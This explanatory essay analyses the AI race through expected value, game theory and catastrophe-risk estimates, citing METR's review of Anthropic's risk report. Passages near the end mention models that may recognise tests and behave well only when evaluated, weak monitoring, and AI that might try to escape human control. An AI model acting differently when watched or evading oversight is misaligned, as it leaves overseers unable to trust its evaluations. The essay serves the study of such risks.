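# Accepting a risk of catastrophe to win the AI race: expected value, the prisoner's dilemma, and the search for a deal

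## What does it mean to accept a risk of catastrophe in order to win?

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states each try to be the first to build a more powerful AI system. Many participants in the current race also think such a system could cause a catastrophe, meaning an outcome that ruins winner and loser alike, such as permanent loss of human control over AI. Suppose a developer thinks its next system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and expects a rival to build a similar system first if it waits. It can race, which means developing as fast as possible and giving up some safety to be first. Or it can hold back, which means developing at the slower pace that safety work requires, whatever the rival does.

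The 10% is close to what some insiders believe. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic. In a September 2026 post that appears in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, have both given probabilities of 10% or more. These figures are for AI as a whole, though, and someone who says 10% for the decade may well think the next model is much less risky.

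Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of catastrophe depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems, and he rejects the picture of AI as "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, part of the 10% risk that a racing developer faces comes from the racing.

AI laboratories face this choice in late 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called on 30 November for limits on what their industry may build. More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories had already signed a petition in July, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories think any laboratory would lose too much by slowing down alone.

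### Companies and states

Companies and states can both face this choice, but they have different things to lose. A company that comes second may lose customers, revenue and market position, or go out of business, but it doesn't lose its independence to a foreign power, as a state might. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading laboratories could in theory slow down whenever they liked. In practice they compete hard to build the best model, and in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for very large share offerings, though OpenAI had said it would not go public that year.

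A state might accept a risk of catastrophe in order to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two great powers and takes a state's main interests to be survival, prosperity and its position among other states. The great fear is that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In the version that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes as the most common, an authoritarian state uses that lead to dominate the world permanently. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had something like this in mind when he said in September that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

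Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, observe that several races overlap, among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. The rewards they list for coming first include some that a company would want (influence over standards and access to new markets) and some that concern governments (geopolitical leverage and military advantage). Their own model leaves out firms as separate players and assumes that governments steer them. That is a reasonable simplification for a model, but people who argue about racing often switch between the company race and the state race without noticing. A common defence of racing is "if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse", where "they" could mean another laboratory in the same city or China.

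It matters which rival a laboratory is racing. If Anthropic slows down and OpenAI does not, the American lead over China stays roughly where it was, so the danger from China is a poor reason for one American laboratory to race another. Amodei nearly concedes this. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that the American lead over authoritarian states limits how far companies in democracies can slow down. On that reasoning, China limits the total slowdown that American laboratories can agree on, but within that limit they keep racing because of each other. Unlike states, they also have a government above them that could bind them all by law.

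### Expected value

Expected value is one way to compare racing with holding back. It is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Roussel and colleagues distinguish three outcomes of a race: a player wins safely, it loses safely but can still enjoy some of the benefits of the rival's system, or a catastrophe strikes everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe win is worth 100 to the developer, a safe loss 20, a catastrophe −1,000, and a world in which nobody builds the system 0. Suppose also that the developer's system and the rival's each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that whoever builds without waiting comes first.

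| | Probability | Developer builds first | Developer waits, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.9 | 100 | 20 |
| Catastrophe | 0.1 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| **Expected value** | | **−10** | **−82** |

Both totals are negative, so on these numbers the developer would rather that nobody built the system. But building still scores 72 points higher than waiting. The catastrophe lowers both totals by the same amount, so the gap comes entirely from the difference between winning and losing. A developer can therefore think its own project is a bad bet for the world and for itself, and still conclude that it should go ahead.

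The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will certainly build, and build something just as dangerous. If the rival would have waited too, building leaves the developer 10 points worse off than waiting. So the developer and the rival each have to predict what the other will do.

### When the rival is choosing too

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices like this, where each player's result depends on what the others choose. Its basic tool is the payoff matrix, a table of what each player gets from every combination of choices. In each cell of the matrix below, the developer's payoff comes first and the rival's second.

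| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | R, R | S, T |
| **Developer races** | T, S | P, P |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains these standard letters. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, which here means holding back. T is the temptation, the payoff for defecting (here, racing) while the other cooperates. S is the sucker's payoff, for cooperating while the other defects, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. The players' rankings of these four payoffs determine what kind of game they are in.

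In a prisoner's dilemma the ranking is T > R > P > S. The name comes from a story about two prisoners in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each of them freedom for confessing while the other stays silent. If both confess, both serve time, with early parole; if neither does, both get token sentences. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but two confessions leave both worse off than two silences would have. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare put numbers on the game, with 4 for a player's best outcome and 1 for its worst:

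| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Developer races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can bring down a stag only if they work together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Both players do best when they cooperate, so R and T change places and the ranking becomes R > T > P > S. T and P can also be equal, because a hunter who goes after a rabbit can catch it whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this game a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025).

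| Stag hunt | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Developer races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Swapping those two numbers changes the developer's problem a good deal, which is easiest to see from its best reply to each thing the rival might do:

| If the rival... | Best reply in the prisoner's dilemma | Best reply in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| holds back | race (4 beats 3) | hold back (4 beats 3) |
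| races | race (2 beats 1) | race (2 beats 1) |

A dominant strategy is a player's best choice whatever the other player does. Racing is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, but the stag hunt has no dominant strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a player with a dominant strategy needs to know only its own payoffs. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma could therefore choose without any intelligence about its rival, but in a stag hunt it would badly need that intelligence, because its best choice depends on what the rival does.

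Expected value shows how the two games differ. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back, and treat the numbers in the matrices as real quantities, though strictly they are only rankings. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 2q, while racing is worth 4q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 2q, so racing is better by one point at every value of q. In the stag hunt, holding back is worth 1 + 3q and racing 2 + q, so holding back is better when q is above one half. That threshold depends on these particular numbers, and a lower payoff for holding back while the rival races would raise it.

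The remaining term is Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. To find the equilibria, go through the outcomes and ask whether anyone would want to switch:

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | Either gains by racing | **Nobody gains by switching** |
| One holds back, one races | The one holding back gains by racing | Either gains by matching the other |
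| Both race | **Nobody gains by switching** | **Nobody gains by switching** |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to race, even though both would prefer to hold back together. In the stag hunt, holding back together is also an equilibrium, so players who trust each other can keep to it, while players who do not can get stuck racing. People disagree about which of these games the AI race resembles, if either.

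### Three claims about racing

Bessent's fuller remark was that the United States "can't pause" because China won't. Someone who says this could be claiming at least three different things: that racing has the higher expected value, that rational rivals will race, or that racing is permissible. "The Chinese won't pause" is a prediction about a rival, while "Nothing else matters" is a judgment about value. The word "can't" makes a decision sound like an impossibility, so the question of whether it is permissible for the United States to keep racing never comes up.

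The claim that racing has the higher expected value is about one player's own bet. It depends on probabilities and values like the ones in the first table. It also depends on what racing is compared with, so saying that racing "has positive expected value" tells us little unless the alternative is named. Building came out 72 points ahead of letting the rival build, but 10 points behind a world where nobody builds.

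The claim that rational rivals will race is about both players, so it needs more support than a calculation made from one side. It follows from the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt, where holding back is just as rational for players who expect it of each other. Roussel and colleagues note that their method identifies the stable outcomes but not which strategy the other player will actually choose. Real players may not always defect even in a prisoner's dilemma. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the mathematicians usually credited with discovering the game, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the pair sometimes cooperated. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that a hundred rounds are a different game from one, and that defecting might still be the rational choice in a single round. He was right about that, but it remains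 an open question whether an AI race is more like one round or a hundred.

Whether racing is permissible is a moral question, and a payoff matrix is poorly suited to answering it. The matrix includes only the two racers' choices and payoffs, but everyone else would share in the catastrophe too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the moral question from self-interest. They argue against "AGI Racing", the view that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches the most competent people at every kind of intellectual work) serves a nation's own interests. To hold that a nation *morally* should race, they say, one must also think that its victory would be much better for the world than a rival's.

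An American official can say that about a race with China and expect many people to agree. It is harder for one American laboratory to say it about another, though Anthropic has tried a similar argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's founding aim as a "race to the top", in which a careful developer succeeds commercially and its competitors have to compete on safety as well. That is a moral case for taking part in the race, but not for cutting corners to win it, and Amodei calls building the technology too fast "reckless" in the same essay.

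## When does expected value favour racing?

Racing looks most reasonable when the rival is an authoritarian state and the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would bring such an advantage, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also saw danger in the technology itself, and asked whether the free world would manage to avoid destroying itself along the way. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, held that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance".

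Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they set out the case for it carefully. That case rests on four assumptions: developers can build AGI soon, whoever controls AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who controls it, and somebody else is racing or probably will. Supporters also have reasons to think that speed is less harmful than it seems. If AGI would cure diseases and make everyone richer, it is better to have it earlier. Safety researchers may also need the most capable systems, both to study and to help with their work, in which case slowing AI would also slow their research.

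Amodei takes the risk of catastrophe seriously and still thinks that democracies must stay ahead. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw no way to persuade those countries to stop without a means of enforcement. He also worried that a lead could keep growing, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, and that nuclear weapons might not protect a country that fell behind. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

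He did not conclude that democracies should go as fast as possible. In the policy essay he also called for mandatory safety tests and a government power to block dangerous models. In the January essay he wanted to deny China advanced chips to give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully.

### A worked example

A small model can show how much of the case depends on each of these claims. Suppose a developer and one rival are competing to build the decisive system, and only the winner's system matters.

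- The developer values its own safe win at 1, a safe win by the rival at 0.5, and a catastrophe at 0.
- A hurried system causes a catastrophe with probability 10%, and a careful one with probability 2%.
- If both sides go at the same pace, each wins half the time. If only one of them races, it wins 90% of the time.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real probabilities precisely. The 1 and the 0 just set the scale, but the 0.5 is a substantial claim. It means the developer would be indifferent between a safe win by the rival and a coin toss between its own safe win and a catastrophe. Someone who expects the rival to set up a permanent world dictatorship might well feel that way.

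Now suppose the rival will race whatever the developer does. Each product below is the chance that one side wins, times the chance that its system is safe, times the value of that outcome to the developer.

| | Developer races | Developer holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Developer wins safely | 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.450 | 0.1 × 0.98 × 1 = 0.098 |
| Rival wins safely | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 |
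| Catastrophe | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected value** | **0.675** | **0.503** |

Racing comes out well ahead. Holding back gives the developer a safer system, but the developer gets to use it only one time in ten. The other nine times, the world gets the rival's hurried system.

### Changing the inputs

Changing one input at a time, and leaving the others alone, shows which of them matter most.

| Input | Value in the example | Holding back becomes better when it is... |
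|---|---|---|
| Value of the rival's safe win | 0.5 | above about 0.98 |
| Risk from the developer's own hurried system | 10% | above about 44% |
| Risk from a hurried system, whoever builds it | 10% | above about 67% |
| Risk from a careful system | 2% | (never: even at zero, racing is better) |
| Chance that a lone racer wins | 90% | below about 58% |

If a safe win by the rival is worth v, racing is worth 0.45 + 0.45v and holding back is worth 0.098 + 0.81v. The two are equal when v is 0.352/0.36, or about 0.98. Above that threshold, holding back is better, because the developer would rather see the rival win safely than accept about a 2% chance of catastrophe to win itself.

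Whether that position is extreme depends on who the rival is. If "catastrophe" means that everyone dies, and losing means that another American laboratory collects the revenue, a value above 0.98 seems ordinary. Most people would not accept a 2% chance of extinction to change which company comes first. They might put the value much lower if the rival were a government that they expected to abolish free elections everywhere. The developer in the first section's illustration would be at about 0.93 on this scale, and would still narrowly favour racing.

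The effect of a higher risk depends on whose system carries it. If the developer's own hurried system carries a 30% risk while the rival's still carries 10%, racing is worth 0.35 + 0.45v, and holding back becomes better once v exceeds about 0.70. So a developer that suspects its safety work is worse than its rival's has much less reason to race. If hurried systems are equally dangerous on both sides, though, a higher risk strengthens the case for holding back only a little, because a developer that holds back will probably still be exposed to the rival's dangerous system.

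The last row of the table shows the effect of a lead. Suppose the developer is so far ahead that it would win 95% of the time by racing and 90% of the time by being careful. Racing is then worth 0.878 and holding back 0.927, even though a safe win by the rival is worth only 0.5. Amodei's buffer works this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a similar strategy in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), in which a frontrunner "burns" its lead by using some or all of it to take precautions. He finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He also notes that it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead amounts to a few months.

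### Added risk and total risk

In the worked example, the total risk of catastrophe is 10% if the developer races and 9.2% if it holds back. The second figure combines a 2% risk in the one case in ten where the developer wins with a 10% risk in the other nine. Racing therefore adds only 0.8 percentage points to the total risk.

A critic can therefore accuse the developer of building something with a 10% chance of catastrophe, the developer can reply that building it adds less than one percentage point to the risk, and both can be right. Amodei's remark that others would build AI "nearly as fast" is a claim about added risk. Added risk is what matters for the decision, since the developer can't do anything about danger that would exist anyway. But if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, even an added risk of 0.8 percentage points means 64 million expected deaths.

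The risk that each developer adds by racing can also be small even when much of the total risk is avoidable. If the developer and the rival both held back, the total would fall from 10% to 2%, but if only one did, it would fall by just 0.8 points. Each can truthfully say that its own restraint would hardly help, so both race, and the total risk is five times what it would have been if both had held back.

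The figure of 0.8 also assumes that only the winner's system matters, which makes sense if the winner can immediately prevent everyone else from building a dangerous system. If the loser also finishes its system, and each system has an independent chance of causing a catastrophe, two hurried systems carry a total risk of 19%, while one hurried and one careful system carry 11.8%. The developer therefore adds 7.2 percentage points of risk by racing. Racing is still better if the rival's safe win has a value of 0.5, but holding back now becomes better above about 0.81 instead of 0.98.

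### What if the rival is watching?

So far we have assumed that the rival races whatever the developer does. The argument for racing depends on this assumption more than on any particular number. If the rival would hold back whenever the developer did, the developer would be choosing between an expected value of 0.675 if both race and 0.735 if neither does, so holding back would be better.

The added risk also depends on why the rival races. If the rival would race regardless, the developer's racing adds 0.8 percentage points of risk. If the rival races only because the developer does, the developer's racing raises the total risk from 2% to 10%, an increase of 8 points, or ten times as much. A laboratory that says "they'll build it anyway" needs to have checked that its rivals would still race if it didn't.

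Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, though they find such certainty implausible and think that a country can influence what its opponent does. In his January essay, Amodei is close to certain that authoritarian countries will race, because of the technology's enormous value and the lack of any meaningful enforcement. These are reasons to expect an agreement to be difficult, but they don't establish that China would go just as fast if America slowed down. A country might well speed up because it feared falling behind. Amodei is much less fatalistic about rival companies, and suggests that industry standards and regulation could handle the race among those in democracies. So even on his view, an American laboratory can't treat its American competitors' conduct as fixed in the way that it might treat China's.

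### How much risk would be worth taking without a rival?

If the benefits of AI would justify a 10% risk of catastrophe even in a world with no rivals, a racing developer's project is worthwhile in itself. Otherwise, the case for it depends entirely on what the rival would do.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Stanford economist Jones (2023) works out how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and the society decides how long to run it. Jones says he made up the risk figures only to illustrate the trade-off.

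Whether to keep running the AI depends on how highly people value a year of life compared with a year's consumption. For Americans the ratio is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10 here. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and each extra dollar does less for them, so they should stop when it reaches 10.

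How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich the person already is. The ratio then rises slowly and reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, by which time the society has accepted a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and the ratio reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%. The society stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the society should never turn the AI on, even when γ is 1, because the growth rate divided by the risk is only 5 and the ratio is already higher than that.

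In a second model, all the risk comes at once, and AI may also help people live longer. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction that the society should accept. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year and 1% of people would die each year.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
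| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption does not justify a 10% risk of extinction, but doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years does. Consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit, whereas extra years of life are in the same units as the years people stand to lose. Accepting a 10% risk for growth alone therefore requires a γ close to 1. Jones finds this unappealing because it would make any risk short of certain extinction acceptable in return for infinite consumption.

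His model leaves out the options of waiting and of paying to make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, extends it to include growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. After a correction to the code in 2025, pausing is the better choice in the extended model for some input values. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build AI and estimates how much spending on safety is justified. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. After allowing for the possibility that the money does little good, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing.

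Bostrom's 2026 paper considers a much larger gain in life expectancy. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some medical revolution. Suppose that people have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 by keeping their death rate at that of healthy 20-year-olds. If x is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33.3%.

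The 97% cutoff applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, and Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at that risk. Most of the paper is about launching later, after safety research has lowered the risk. About 2.5% of the people now alive would die during each year of waiting, so waiting makes sense only while safety improves fast enough to make up for those deaths. For a system with a 20% risk, he finds that the best delay is about eight months if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and 2.6 years if it halves the risk each year. For the 10% system in the worked example, his formula gives no delay at the slower rate and about a year and a half at the faster one.

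*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), an earlier model, also weighs the danger of launching against the dangers of waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors should be willing to take even bigger risks.

Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly until developers can build AGI, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before they deploy it fully. Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, treats both Bostrom's paper and Amodei's January essay as arguments for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Acceleration seems a fair description of Bostrom's advice for the years before AGI, but not of the pause he recommends once it arrives.

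The high cutoffs depend on counting only the interests of people alive today, as Bostrom acknowledges. If possible future people count as well, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive today, and he cites his own earlier work showing that very long delays could then be best. In Jones's model, giving the future more weight lowers the cutoff towards zero if AI only makes people richer, but in one version raises it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because future people would live longer too. Both models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

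Even if we accept all the assumptions of Bostrom's simplest model, only competition with a rival could justify rushing to save a year or two. Suppose that the hurried system from the worked example, with its 10% risk, is ready now, while the careful one, with its 2% risk, takes longer. If people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, they can expect to live longer by waiting for the careful system, provided that it takes less than about three and a half extra years.

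## How well is the probability of catastrophe known?

The 10% risk of catastrophe that the worked example gave a hurried system is a judgement rather than a measurement. People can know a probability in different ways. An insurer knows roughly how likely a house is to burn down because many houses have burned down before. An engineer can use well-tested physics to work out how likely a new bridge is to fail, even if nobody has built one like it. A doctor may estimate a probability by judgement, which is still useful if the doctor's past estimates have been about right. For AI, there are no past catastrophes to count, and no tested theory predicts what a superintelligence would do. The people making the judgement also have no track record, because the event they are predicting has never happened.

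### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos faced a risk to the whole world that they could calculate. Some had asked whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Its heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough for the reaction to spread around the planet.

In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the reasons why a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates. Hot air loses energy mainly as radiation from its electrons, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent. Where the physicists were unsure, they assumed the worst case. For instance, they did not know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed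 that every collision caused a reaction. Even then, they found that the losses "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. At the temperature where the margin was smallest, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature.

The three physicists ended less confidently, writing that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable". In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore laboratory ruled out a runaway reaction in the Earth's air or oceans. They found that a reaction in the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and a 20-million-megaton bomb to start it.

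A calculation like this produces a safety margin, and most of the remaining risk is that the calculation is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Suppose that one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, and that a mistake would leave a 1% chance that the air could burn. The risk is then at least one in 100,000, whatever the calculated margin. Weapons designers at Los Alamos did make a serious mistake with a hydrogen bomb tested in 1954. They wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would add nothing to the explosion, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so.

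People usually quote a figure from Arthur Compton, who ran the wartime project's laboratory in Chicago. The writer Pearl Buck interviewed him for a magazine article in 1959 and, according to Nautilus, wrote that he would let the project continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. The science writer John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, says Compton approved the test because the odds were "slightly less" than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, told Horgan that it had never occurred to him that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. After the war, though, Bethe had told a Senate committee only that this seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. The 1946 calculation gives no probability, so we can't use it to tell which version of Compton's figure is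 right.

Compton's limit was very strict, whichever version we believe. Buck quoted him as saying it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. If he would have accepted defeat rather than a risk above three in a million, he valued a safe win by the rival at about 0.999997 on the worked example's scale. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times his limit.

### What researchers and developers say

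In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was about 16% because a minority gave very high figures. Another group answered a version that named a specific cause, human inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

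Changes in wording shifted other answers even more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the survey's estimate of a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked instead about automating every occupation, the estimated date for a 50% chance was 2116. Only about 15% of the researchers they invited took part, and all of them answered before the current generation of AI existed.

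Prominent individuals disagree even more. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, and quotes two quite different estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

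| Who | What the figure is about | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | AI wipes out humanity | below 0.01% |
| Survey of researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | median 5% |
| Hinton, as advice to governments | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years | 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | above 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
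| Hinton, April 2024 | "The existential threat", with no date | above 50% |
| MIRI | Someone builds superintelligence with current methods | expects extinction |

Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include outcomes that most people would survive, and MIRI's view is only about what happens if someone builds superintelligence. But these differences can hardly explain the gap between LeCun and MIRI. Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and thought it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none.

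Even from a reliable estimate of the overall probability of an AI catastrophe, a developer could not tell how much risk it would add by hurrying its next system.

### What METR made of Anthropic's estimate

A developer can study its own models more closely than any survey respondent can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the danger from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low".

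Anthropic expresses the likelihood of its main claims in words. It considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. It gives four arguments for this, and rates the conclusion of each as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that behaved well because it recognised a test could undermine more than one of the four arguments, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

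METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

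The review was fairly light. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

If the risk is low mainly because the models are not very capable, it may not stay low for the next model, which is the one a racing developer has to decide about. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later raised a similar concern about AI that automates AI research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

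Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks the problem goes beyond one company's report. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. She also thinks the companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that outside investigators should focus on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

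### Three ways to underestimate the risk

In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler described the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option that looks best to be worse than it looks. Suppose a laboratory has four plans for training its next system safely, and each really carries a 10% risk. The laboratory's estimates are unbiased but noisy, so each is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. It picks the plan with the lowest estimate. At least one of the four estimates will be 5% in fifteen cases out of sixteen, so on average the chosen plan will seem to carry a risk of about 5.6%, little more than half the true figure.

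The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and further when the evidence is poor. The curse can make either racing or holding back look better than it is, since it affects whichever option ranks highest. But a laboratory that keeps adjusting a model until it passes the safety tests is especially exposed to it.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several parties could each take the same step alone. Suppose five laboratories could build a system that is too dangerous to build, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe enough. The chance that at least one of them builds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If they agreed to follow a majority vote, at least three would have to make the same mistake, and the chance would fall to 6%.

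As Rendall and colleagues point out, even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide for everyone. Laboratories that read the same research and hire each other's staff will tend to make the same mistakes, so the figure of 67% is too high for them and a vote would help them less than in the example. A developer that finds all its competitors unwilling to build something should still wonder what they have noticed. The curse also partly supports the claim that "someone will build it anyway", since each additional laboratory makes that more likely.

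Self-interest can bias an estimate even if nobody lies. Suppose again that the true risk is 10% and that a fair test gives 5% or 15% with equal chances. A laboratory accepts a result of 5%, but if it gets 15%, it suspects a fault in the test, runs it again and reports the second result. It will report 5% three times out of four, so its reported risk will average 7.5%.

Cotra notes that outside scientists would also suffer from a catastrophe, but gain much less than company employees do from going faster. She expects standards written with the scientists' help to strike a different balance between safety and speed. Interests can also push estimates of the risk up. An organisation that exists to warn about AI has reasons to find it dangerous, and a company may impress investors by describing its product as powerful enough to end the world.

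### Choosing with a vague probability

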